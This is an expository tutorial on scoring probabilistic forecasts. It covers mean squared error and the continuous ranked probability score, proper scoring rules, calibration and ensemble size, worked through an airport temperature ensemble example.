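# Scoring probabilistic estimates with mean squared error and CRPS, and why the scores cannot be compared across variables

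## Probabilistic estimates and what it means to score them

A probabilistic estimate assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity, whereas an ordinary estimate gives one number. Weather services issue probabilistic estimates every day, the Bank of England includes them in its inflation report, and epidemiologists used them to project deaths from COVID-19. Once the quantity has been measured, a scoring rule turns the estimate and the measured value into a single number, the score. Two of the most common scores are the mean squared error (MSE), which depends only on how far a single best guess was from the measured value, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which uses all the stated probabilities. Lower is better for both, but scores for different variables cannot be compared.

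### One temperature, four members

A variable is a quantity to estimate, together with its unit, such as the noon temperature at an airport in °C. In this example, a case is one noon's temperature, estimated the day before and then measured. The method is whatever produces the estimates, such as a computer model or a person with long experience of the local weather.

Suppose the method runs a weather model four times from slightly different starting conditions and gets 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C. These four values are the members of an ensemble. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) describes the usual interpretation, in which the members approximate samples from a probability distribution and are equally plausible. The four values therefore represent a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the method assigns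 to all possible values. Here, each member has a probability of one quarter. The observation is the thermometer reading at noon the next day, 22 °C.

Both scores are easier to follow with the cumulative distribution function, $F(x)$: for any temperature $x$, the probability that the observation comes out at $x$ or below. For an ensemble this function is a staircase with one equal step at each member, as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) writes it. With four members each step is 0.25 high. The function is 0 below 18 °C, 0.25 from 18 up to 20, 0.5 from 20 up to 22, 0.75 from 22 up to 24, and 1 from there on. (Read literally, this rules out 19 °C, which nobody believes. Four members are a coarse stand-in for a smoother curve, and working ensembles have more.)

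The estimate is a distribution and the observation is one number, so, as Bröcker and Smith (2006) point out in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, one cannot simply measure the distance between them as if they were two points. A scoring rule $S(F, y)$ takes the distribution $F$ and the observation $y$ and returns a number. Squared error reduces the ensemble to its mean, 21 °C, and squares the 1 °C difference from the observation, while the CRPS uses the whole distribution.

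### Why one day proves little

The squared error on a single day does not show how good a forecasting method is. Suppose the ensemble is perfect, meaning that 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C are the only possible outcomes and all four are equally likely. On half of such days the observation is 1 °C from the ensemble mean and the squared error is 1 °C². On the other half it is 3 °C away and the squared error is 9 °C². The method is equally good on all of these days. A method that always forecasts 24 °C would have a squared error of 0 on one day in four.

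Bröcker and Smith call it "difficult, if not impossible" to evaluate a single probability forecast usefully. What one needs is an archive of many forecasts with their observations, and the average score over all $N$ of them:

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(F_i, y_i)$$

The distribution $F_i$ carries an index because the method normally issues a fresh one for each case.

Behind this average stands an ideal quantity, the expected score, which is the average that the method would get over endless cases of the same kind. If the observations follow a distribution $G$ and the method reports $F$, the expected score is

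$$S(F, G) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\,[S(F, Y)]$$

which means: work out the score for every possible outcome, weight each by its true probability, and add up. For the perfect ensemble the expected squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 °C². For the rival who always announces 24 °C it is (36 + 16 + 4 + 0)/4 = 14 °C². Luck has dropped out, and the better method has the lower number.

An average score over a finite number of cases only approximates the expected score, and it can take many cases to get close. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2018), in *Verification*, ran a simulation in which the observations came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 and a mean that varied around 25. Four forecasters each estimated the mean and the spread from 300 earlier values, but one assumed a normal distribution, one a t, one a log-normal and one a Gumbel (a lopsided curve). After 1,000 cases,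 which is nearly three years of daily forecasts, the log-normal forecaster had a better average CRPS than the other three, although the normal forecaster had the right shape. After a million cases the normal forecaster led. The log-normal assumption was only mildly wrong, since a log-normal curve with this mean and spread looks much like a normal curve.

### Scores that reward dishonesty

Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't fix a badly designed score. One such score divides the squared error by the variance that the method itself stated. This sounds fair because a miss of 3 °C ought to count for less if the method had warned that the day was uncertain. The variance of the four members, meaning their average squared distance from their mean, is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 °C². With the observation at 22 °C, the score is 1/5 = 0.2.

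Now let the forecaster keep the mean at 21 °C but stretch the members to 15, 19, 23 and 27 °C. The variance rises to 20 and the score falls to 1/20 = 0.05. The forecaster has learned nothing new and has reported something that they do not believe, and the score is four times better. This is no accident of the day, because the expected score is

$$\frac{(\mu_F - \mu_G)^2 + \sigma_G^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

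where $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F^2$ are the stated mean and variance and $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G^2$ the true ones. The forecaster controls the denominator and can make the whole thing as small as they like. With a large enough stated variance even a badly wrong mean stops mattering. Thorarinsdottir (2021), in *Forecast evaluation II*, sets this very score as an exercise for students, asking whether a forecaster could hedge it, which here means improving the score by reporting something other than one's real belief.

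Meteorologists met the problem early. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier in 1950 was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, gave the first clear statement of the general condition in 1956. A scoring rule is proper if, for all distributions $F$ and $G$,

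$$S(G, G) \le S(F, G)$$

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes $G$ cannot expect a better score from reporting anything else. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference, treats scores as rewards to maximise, so its inequality is reversed but equivalent.

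Bröcker and Smith argue that whether a score is proper matters even when nobody has a motive to cheat, and they seem right. An improper score can rate a wrong distribution as better than the one the observations come from, so it misleads a researcher who is choosing between two computer models. The problem is worse if the researcher tunes a model by minimising the score, because the tuning will produce a hedged estimate even though nobody intended it.

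The repair for the example is small. The Dawid–Sebastiani score adds the logarithm of the stated variance, so that a wide distribution costs something:

$$\frac{(y - \mu_F)^2}{\sigma_F^2} + \log \sigma_F^2$$

The score is 0.2 + 1.61 = 1.81 for the original ensemble and 0.05 + 3.00 = 3.05 for the stretched one, so stretching no longer improves the score. In expectation, the first term becomes the ratio above and the logarithm is unchanged, which matches the formula in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024). When the forecast mean is correct, the expected score is $\sigma_G^2/\sigma_F^2 + \log \sigma_F^2$. Its derivative with respect to $\sigma_F^2$ is zero only at $\sigma_F^2 = \sigma_G^2$, so the expected score is lowest when the forecast variance equals the true variance.

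The improper ratio is still useful if we don't treat it as a score to minimise. When the stated mean and variance are both right, its expected value is 1, so an average well above 1 suggests over-confidence and one well below 1 suggests over-caution. Moore, Rosato and Maskell (2021) defend it on these grounds in *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules*. They made three-week forecasts of daily COVID-19 deaths in England with seven settings of a parameter that controls how quickly the contact rate in their model can change. At a setting of 0.005 the ratio was 2.40, and the forecast was over-confident, missing most of the later observations. Minimising the ratio would have been a mistake, because raising the setting from 0.025 to 0.05 lowered the ratio from 0.34 to 0.28 but increased the mean squared error from 4,690 to 44,607 and worsened the Dawid–Sebastiani score. They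 instead chose the setting whose ratio was closest to 1 from below.

Adding the stated variance to the squared error, instead of dividing by it, has the opposite flaw and rewards forecasters for understating their uncertainty. The reasoning behind the sum is that a good estimate has a small error and a small spread. For the four members it gives 1 + 5 = 6 °C², which is also the average squared distance of the individual members from the observation. (Confusingly, Bröcker and Smith call this quantity the "Mean Square Error".) If the ensemble is perfect, reporting it honestly gives an expected score of 5 + 5 = 10 °C², but putting all four members at 21 °C lowers the expected score to 5 + 0 = 5 °C².

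The squared error of the ensemble mean is proper, because its expected value, $\sigma_G^2 + (\mu_F - \mu_G)^2$, is smallest when the forecast has the right mean. It is not strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's mean. Four members at 21 °C get the same score as members at 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C, even though the temperature in the perfect-ensemble example is never 21 °C. The CRPS is strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) gives short proofs for both scores. It also shows that averaging a proper score over cases keeps it proper, even if the true distribution changes from case to case, because the honest report for each case minimises that case's term in the sum.

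### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is one of two things that make a probabilistic estimate good. A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the method gave a 70% chance of rain. According to Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, an ensemble is calibrated if nobody could tell the observation from a random draw from the predictive distribution. With four members, the observation can fall below all of them, above all of them, or in one of the three gaps between them, and over many days it should fall in each of these five places about one time in five. If it falls outside the members much more than two times in five, the ensemble is too narrow.

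Sharpness is how narrow a probabilistic estimate is, so the ensemble of 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C is sharper than that of 15, 19, 23 and 27 °C. It depends only on the estimates and can be measured before the temperature is observed, whereas checking calibration requires observations. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

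Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to show why calibration alone is not enough. On each of 10,000 occasions, a computer draws a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the observation from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. One forecaster knows $\mu$ each time and reports the right distribution. Another ignores $\mu$ and always reports the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Meteorologists call this kind of forecast climatology. To check calibration, Gneiting and colleagues computed the value of each forecaster's $F$ at each observation (0.75 in the temperature example). For a calibrated method, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters passed this check, as did two others who reported distorted distributions every time.

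A proper score does separate the two forecasters. The expected squared error is 1 for the one who knows $\mu$ and 2 for the one who relies on climatology. The improper ratio has an expected value of 1 for both (1/1 and 2/2), so it can reveal a wrongly stated variance but not a forecaster's ignorance of $\mu$.

### What a lower score can mean

Propriety guarantees that no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but it does not settle the order of two imperfect reports. Suppose the true variance is 4 °C². Method A has the right mean but states a variance of 1, and method B has a mean that is off by 0.5 °C but states the right variance. Squared error and the Dawid–Sebastiani score are both proper, but they rank these methods differently. The expected squared error is 4 for A and 4.25 for B, so A ranks first. The expected Dawid–Sebastiani score is 4 for A and about 2.45 for B,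 so B ranks first. Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data removes this kind of disagreement, so the choice of score has to reflect which faults matter for the purpose at hand.

The other limit is that the inequality $S(G, G) \le S(F, G)$ has the same $G$ on both sides, so it only compares two reports about the same thing. If the second score is for a different variable, or for different days, there are two distributions of outcomes and the inequality no longer applies. This matters even for a single airport. On days when 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C are equally likely, nobody can get an expected squared error below 5 °C². On calmer days, when only 20 and 22 °C are possible and both are equally likely, a perfect forecaster expects 1 °C². A method that averages 4 °C² on the calmer days is doing badly, even though its score is lower than the best expected score on the other days. Gneiting and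 Raftery warn against confusing how predictable a thing is with how well somebody predicted it, and changing the variable also changes the unit. The lower of two scores may come from a better method or only from an easier quantity, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

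## Mean squared error for an ensemble

There are two ways to take the squared error of an ensemble. One can square the gap between the ensemble mean and the observation, or square each member's own gap and average the squares. The mean squared error (MSE) of an ensemble normally refers to the ensemble mean. For $N$ cases, with $M$ members $x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,M}$ and an observation $y_i$ in case $i$, it is

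$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\bar x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \bar x_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x_{i,m}$$

In the one-day airport example, the squared error of the ensemble mean is 1 °C². The members, at 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C, differ from the observed 22 °C by −4, −2, 0 and 2 °C. Their squared errors are 16, 4, 0 and 4 °C², which average 6 °C².

### Why the mean beats the average member

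The gap between 6 and 1 is exactly the ensemble variance, 5 °C². This happens with any ensemble on any day. Write a member's error as the error of the mean plus the member's distance from the mean, $x_m - y = (\bar x - y) + (x_m - \bar x)$, then square it and average over the members:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (x_m - y)^2 = (\bar x - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (x_m - \bar x)^2 + \frac{2(\bar x - y)}{M}\sum_m (x_m - \bar x)$$

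Distances from a mean always add up to zero (here −3, −1, 1 and 3), so the last sum vanishes. What remains is

$$\text{average member error} = \text{error of the mean} + \text{ensemble variance}$$

or 6 = 1 + 5 °C². Machine-learning researchers call this the ambiguity decomposition and credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) applies it to AI agents that each put a probability on the same question, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it to explain why an average of several AI models beats the typical model by exactly as much as the models disagree. Suppose two models give 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that then happens, which counts as an outcome of 1. Their squared errors average 0.10, and the averaged forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09.

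So the MSE of the ensemble mean is never larger than the average MSE of its members. Climate scientists noticed a stronger result in the Fifth Assessment Report of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, where the mean of the climate models often beat all or almost all of them. The identity alone can't explain this, but Rougier's *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error* offers a simple account. Suppose model $i$ has a constant bias $\mu_i$ plus independent local errors with variance $\sigma^2$. Over many locations, the MSE of model $i$ approaches $\mu_i^2 + \sigma^2$, while the MSE of the mean of $k$ models approaches $\bar\mu^2 + \sigma^2/k$. Averaging nearly removes the local errors, so the mean easily beats the individual models if the biases are smaller than $\sigma$, even when the biases all have the same sign. Rougier simulated 42 models over only 22 regions with 30 sets of such biases,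 and in each set the mean had a probability of at least 0.94 of beating all 42 models.

### The part that no forecaster can remove

An ensemble mean can also miss because the outcome itself is uncertain. Let the outcome $Y$ have mean $\mu_G$ and variance $\sigma_G^2$, and let the forecaster fix $\bar x$ in advance. Then $Y - \bar x = (Y - \mu_G) + (\mu_G - \bar x)$. Squaring and taking expectations gives a cross term, $2(\mu_G - \bar x)\,\mathbb{E}(Y - \mu_G)$, which is zero because $Y$ is on average equal to $\mu_G$. Therefore

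$$\mathbb{E}(Y - \bar x)^2 = \sigma_G^2 + (\bar x - \mu_G)^2$$

The forecaster chooses $\bar x$ but has no influence on $\sigma_G^2$. At the airport, the rival who always announces 24 °C therefore has an expected squared error of 14 °C², of which no forecaster could avoid 5 °C² and the other 3² = 9 °C² comes from the wrong mean.

How much of the squared error cannot be removed depends on what the forecaster could know. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, relying on climatology raised the expected squared error from 1 to 2, and a forecaster who did not know the mean for each occasion could not avoid the increase.

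### How many members

If the members are random draws, the ensemble mean is random too. Suppose $M$ members come independently from the true distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. Their mean is right on average but scatters around $\mu_G$ with variance $\sigma^2/M$. That scatter is the expected value of $(\bar x - \mu_G)^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSE}] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2$$

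Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, get the same result by expanding the square. With one member it is $2\sigma^2$, since the member and the outcome each stray from the true mean by their own chance amount. For the airport, where $\sigma^2$ is 5 °C²:

| Members | Expected MSE (°C²) | Its square root (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.16 |
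| 4 | 6.25 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.35 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 2.26 |
| no limit | 5 | 2.24 |

(The perfect ensemble of the previous section had four members and an expected squared error of 5 °C², because it contained each possible outcome exactly once and its mean was always 21 °C. Four random draws might be 18, 18, 20 and 24 °C, with a mean of 20.)

A model that produces one realistic forecast, with weather as varied as real weather, therefore has twice the expected MSE of an average that never occurs in nature. A forecast that omits a feature can also have a lower MSE than one that puts it in the wrong place. In an example from *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields* (Skok and Pic, 2026), the observation is a line of 101 points with the value 50 and a bump up to 70 near one end. A forecast with the bump in the right place had an MSE of 0.19, one with no bump had 65.07, and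 one with a bump of the right size and shape 50 points away had 135.01. The misplaced bump caused errors both where the real bump was and where the forecast put it, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Rougier warns that research groups judged on MSE will be tempted to publicise their ensemble mean, although an average of possible climate states need not be a possible state.

The formula assumes independent members, and real ones often share mistakes. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) gives the general version, due to Ueda and Nakano (1996). It replaces $\sigma^2/M$ by

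$$\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Cov}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of one member and $\mathrm{Cov}$ the covariance between two, and it adds any squared bias. Suppose that a faulty wind reading affects all members, so that their variance is 5 °C² and their covariance 2 °C². Four members then add 2.75 °C² to the unavoidable part and fifty members add 2.06. No number of members brings it below 2.

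Ensemble size also affects comparisons between methods. Two equally good methods, one with 4 members and one with 50, have expected MSEs of 6.25 and 5.1 °C², a 23% difference due only to ensemble size. (CRPS also depends on ensemble size, as the next section explains.) *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (Spaeth and Roberts, 2026) multiplies the MSE by $M/(M+1)$ to estimate the MSE of an infinitely large ensemble. This correction is exact only if the ensemble is already perfect. Four members all at 21 °C have an expected MSE of 5 °C², which the correction lowers to 4 °C², below the lowest achievable expected MSE. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) instead subtracts the ensemble variance divided by $M$. This is zero for the four identical members, so their expected MSE stays at 5 °C². The subtraction seems the better choice for imperfect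 ensembles, although the paper uses it only when comparing spread with error and otherwise reports the uncorrected MSE.

### Comparing spread with error

If the ensemble is right, the observation behaves like one more member. An article from ECMWF, the European weather centre, uses this idea to explain the standard check that the members' typical distance from their mean matches the typical error of that mean.

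With few members the match is not exact, because each member pulls the mean towards itself and the observation does not. For independent draws, the expected squared distance from the ensemble mean is $(1 - 1/M)\sigma^2$ for a member and $(1 + 1/M)\sigma^2$ for the observation. With four members at the airport, these are 3.75 and 6.25 °C². They add up to 10 °C², the expected squared error of a single member, as the identity requires.

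The correction depends on how one computes the variance. Dividing the sum of squared distances by $M$ gives an expected variance of $(1 - 1/M)\sigma^2$, so the MSE should be $(M+1)/(M-1)$ times the variance. Dividing by $M-1$ gives $\sigma^2$ on average, and the MSE should be $(M+1)/M$ times the variance. Both versions are in print. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, divides by $M-1$ and defines

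$$\text{spread-skill ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{RMSE}}$$

where spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance and RMSE is the square root of the MSE. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) has $M-1$ and $M+1$ under the root, which fits a variance computed by dividing by $M$. Mixing the two conventions shifts the ratio by 15% for four members and by 1% for fifty.

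An ensemble is normally too narrow if the ratio is below 1 and too wide if it is above 1. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) found that GenCast was often too wide at longer lead times, while their own model tended to be slightly too narrow.

Measurement error and bias make a good spread look too small. The thermometer's inaccuracy adds to the MSE but not to the spread, so Leutbecher (2024), in *Ensemble Verification II*, suggests adding the same kind of noise to the members before checking them. *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) gives both measurement error and bias as possible reasons why, with 10 members, the RMSE for temperature exceeded the spread by far more than the 5% that the formula allows.

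An ensemble can pass the check and still make errors that were easy to avoid, because different faults can cancel. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) show this in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* In one of their simulations, the truth varied around zero with a variance of 1, and each member had a variance of 4. The ensemble mean departed from normal about 1.8 times as far as the truth did. Yet the ensemble variance was 0.70 and the expected MSE, for 50 members, was 0.71, as the formula requires. Multiplying every ensemble mean by 0.54 in this simulation would have cut the MSE to about 0.02.

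The relation also holds only on average, not day by day. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error. At the airport, the same spread goes with a squared error of 1 °C² on half the days and 9 °C² on the other half. Forecasters often group cases by spread and compare the average spread and error in each group, but Spaeth and Roberts found that this can mislead too. They simulated 200,000 cases with ensembles that were perfect by construction. The groups with the widest spread had smaller errors than their spread implied, and the groups with the narrowest spread had larger ones. The effect grew as the ensembles shrank from 250 members to 11. With few members, an unusually wide ensemble is often wide by chance, and its error is then closer to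 average.

### Same mean, same score

Since MSE depends only on the ensemble's mean, it is proper but not strictly proper. Skok and Pic compared five forecasts against their bump, all with a mean of 50 at every point. Some were narrow and some wide, some changed width along the line, and one had two humps, at 25 and 75, with little probability in between. All five had an MSE of 65.07, but their CRPS ranged from 4.39 to 9.94, and the two-humped forecast was the worst. In another test, a forecast that was certain of 50 had the same MSE as one that gave every value from 0 to 100 the same probability.

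Skok and Pic then replaced each of the five forecasts with 1,000 random members, which broke the ties but gave a misleading ranking. The two-humped forecast came first, with an MSE of 61.74 against 63.71 to 64.61 for the others, because its sampled mean happened to be slightly closer to the observation.

With a small ensemble, a forecaster can lower the expected MSE by giving the members too little spread. A forecaster at the airport who draws four members from the true distribution has an expected MSE of 6.25 °C², while one who writes down the true mean, 21 °C, four times has an expected MSE of 5 °C². This doesn't contradict propriety, which concerns the distribution itself, whose mean has no sampling error. But tuning a small ensemble to minimise its MSE pushes the members together.

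### Root mean squared error and the weight of large errors

The MSE is in °C², which is hard to picture. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the variable's own unit, °C, but its value still depends on the choice of unit. The two MSE values from Moore and colleagues' COVID-19 forecasts, 4,690 and 44,607, correspond to RMSEs of about 68 and 211 deaths a day.

RMSE is the square root of MSE, so the root is taken after the squared errors are averaged. For errors of 1 °C and 3 °C, the MSE is 5 °C² and the RMSE is 2.24 °C, whereas the average error is 2 °C. RMSE and MSE rank methods in the same order on any one set of cases. The ensemble mean's RMSE is never greater than the average of the members' RMSEs, although Rougier writes that this is not certain. RMSE is proportional to the length of the vector of errors, and the ensemble mean's error vector is the average of the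 members' error vectors. By the triangle inequality, an average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths.

Taking the root does not undo the weight that squaring gives to large errors. An error of 10 °C counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 °C. Suppose method A is 1 °C off on 99 days and 10 °C off on the hundredth, and method B is 1.4 °C off every day. A has an MSE of 1.99 °C² and B has 1.96 °C², so B scores better, although A was closer on 99 days out of 100. The one 10 °C error contributes half of A's total, and without that day A's MSE would be 1 °C².

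Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, treat the power to which errors are raised as a choice that sets how strongly outliers count. With a power of 1, A averages 1.09 °C and B 1.4 °C, and the order reverses. Ephrati and Woodfield train their own models on CRPS, partly because it contains no squared errors, so a few extreme cases in a chaotic system disturb the training less. Whether squaring is right depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. An airport that leaves its de-icing crew at home because of a 10 °C miss may well lose more than it would from a hundred misses of 1 °C, and in that case MSE does not give the large miss too much weight.

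## The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predictive distribution with the observation, so unlike the MSE, it can give different scores to four members at 21 °C and to members at 18, 20, 22 and 24 °C. It has the same unit as the variable (°C for the airport), and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

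### A Brier score at every threshold

The CRPS came out of research on how to question experts. In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1973) looked for ways to pay people for stating a probability distribution so that they would do best by stating what they really believed. Such rules already existed, including the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the observed value. Matheson and Winkler objected that these rules depend only on the density at that exact value and give no credit for probability placed close to it.

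Their own rule starts from a yes-or-no question. Pick a threshold, say 21 °C, and ask for the probability that the temperature comes out at or below it. The Brier score is the squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The four-member ensemble gives a probability of 0.5 and the thermometer showed 22 °C, so the Brier score is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. At a threshold of 23 °C it is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. The result depends on an arbitrary threshold, and Matheson and Winkler removed that dependence by integrating over all of them:

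$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf 1\{y \le x\}\big)^2\, dx$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{y \le x\}$ is 0 for every $x$ below the observation and 1 from the observation upwards. In the airport example it jumps at 22 °C. The gap between the two curves is 0.25 from 18 to 20 °C, 0.5 from 20 to 22 °C and 0.25 from 22 to 24 °C, and each stretch is 2 °C wide, so

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = 0.25^2 \times 2 + 0.5^2 \times 2 + 0.25^2 \times 2 = 0.75\ \text{°C}$$

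Most authors now cite Matheson and Winkler's 1976 paper, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, as the origin of the CRPS. In a footnote to the 1973 version, they credit Brown with an apparently equivalent rule, derived differently, which Brown reported in 1974. Epstein had already proposed a version with a few equally weighted thresholds in 1969, called the ranked probability score, from which the CRPS takes its name.

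Gneiting and Raftery define the Brier score as the sum of the squared gaps for "yes" and "no". These are always equal, so their score is twice the one above. Their CRPS formula uses only one of the squared gaps, so integrating their Brier score gives 1.5 °C for the airport, twice the CRPS.

The CRPS squares the difference between the two curves before integrating it. ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025) gives the correct formula but describes the score as the area between the curves. That area is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2 °C, which is the average distance of the four members from the observation. It would make a bad score because a forecaster could do better by hiding uncertainty. If the four temperatures are equally likely, the expected area is 2.5 °C for the honest ensemble and 2 °C for an ensemble with all its members at 21 °C.

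### Distance to the observation, less half the distance between members

The second form of the CRPS shows what the squaring adds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb E|X - y| - \tfrac12\, \mathbb E|X - X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the predictive distribution. For an ensemble of $M$ members the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac1M \sum_{i=1}^{M} |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} |x_i - x_j|$$

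The members differ from the observation by 4, 2, 0 and 2 °C, an average of 2 °C. The six pairs of members differ by 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6 °C, a total of 20 °C. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 40 °C, and dividing it by 32 gives 1.25 °C. The score is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 °C, as before.

The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers $a$ and $b$ can be written as an integral over thresholds, $|a - b| = \int (\mathbf 1\{a \le x\} - \mathbf 1\{b \le x\})^2 dx$. The integrand is 1 where the threshold $x$ has passed one number but not the other, and 0 elsewhere. With $I = \mathbf 1\{y \le x\}$, the expected integrand at a fixed threshold is $F - 2FI + I$ for the first distance and $2F(1-F)$ for the second. Subtracting half of the second from the first leaves $F^2 - 2FI + I$, which equals $(F - I)^2$ because $I$ is either 0 or 1.

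Gneiting and Raftery include the same factor of one half. Leaving it out gives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 °C, but an integral of squares cannot be negative. For a perfect forecast, a member is on average as far from the observation as from another member, because the observation behaves like one more member. ECMWF's guide has the factor in its formulas but mistakenly states that the first distance is half the second. If it were, a perfect forecast would always have an expected score of zero, however uncertain the weather.

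When a forecast is a single value, all its draws are equal, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. Averaged over many cases, it is the mean absolute error. One can therefore use the CRPS to compare single-valued forecasts with ensemble forecasts.

Squaring the distances in the CRPS gives the squared error of the ensemble mean. At the airport, the average squared distance from the observation is 6 °C² and the average squared distance between two draws is 10 °C². Subtracting half of the second from the first gives 1 °C². Gneiting and Raftery treat this as the limiting case of a family of scores that raise the distances to a power between 0 and 2. The scores with powers strictly between 0 and 2 are all strictly proper, but at a power of exactly 2 the mean is the only property of the forecast that affects the score.

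### Quantiles and the missing factor of two

Matheson and Winkler also built a second family of rules, starting from the problem of a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to order. Unsold copies cost money and so do missed sales, and the best order depends on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold copy, the seller should order enough to meet demand on 90% of days. That number is the 0.9 quantile of demand. In general the quantile $F^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the value that the observation stays at or below with probability $\alpha$, and the matching loss for a stated quantile $q$ is

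$$\mathrm{QS}_\alpha(q, y) = (\mathbf 1\{y \le q\} - \alpha)(q - y)$$

Each degree by which $q$ is too low costs $\alpha$, and each degree by which it is too high costs $1 - \alpha$. Matheson and Winkler integrated such losses over all levels $\alpha$ and called the resulting family "completely different" from the one built on thresholds. For the simplest member of each family this turned out to be wrong, apart from a constant:

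$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{QS}_\alpha\big(F^{-1}(\alpha), y\big)\, d\alpha$$

The factor of 2 in the quantile form of the CRPS comes from the square in its integrand. Above the observation, the integrand is $(1 - F(x))^2 = \int_{F(x)}^1 2(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha$. Swapping the order of integration replaces the range of levels at each threshold with the distance from the observation to the quantile at each level. The same argument works below the observation.

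Two recent sources omit the factor of 2 from the integral over quantiles. One is *Ensemble forecasts*, a documentation page for scoringrules, a Python package that computes scores. The other is *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024), if one inserts its definition of the quantile score into its integral. Without the 2, the quantile levels up to 0.25 contribute 0.125 °C to the airport's score, those from 0.25 to 0.5 contribute 0.1875 °C, those from 0.5 to 0.75 contribute nothing because the third member equals the observation, and those above 0.75 contribute 0.0625 °C. The sum is 0.375 °C, half the correct value. The omission does no harm when one program scores every method, but a method scored without the 2 would look twice as good as an equally accurate method scored with it.

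The sum that scoringrules gives for an ensemble does have the 2:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\mathbf 1\{y \le x_{(i)}\} - \frac{2i-1}{2M}\Big]\big(x_{(i)} - y\big)$$

where $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(M)}$ are the members in order. For the airport the terms are 0.5, 0.75, 0 and 0.25, and 1.5 × 2/4 = 0.75 °C. This version is also much faster for large ensembles, since the computer sorts the members once instead of comparing every pair.

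### The expected score

At each threshold the observation either falls at or below it, with true probability $G(x)$, or does not. A forecaster who states $F(x)$ has an expected Brier score of $G(1-G) + (F-G)^2$ there. Adding up over all thresholds gives the result that Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives through integration by parts:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CRPS}] = \int G(x)\big(1 - G(x)\big)\,dx + \int \big(F(x) - G(x)\big)^2 dx$$

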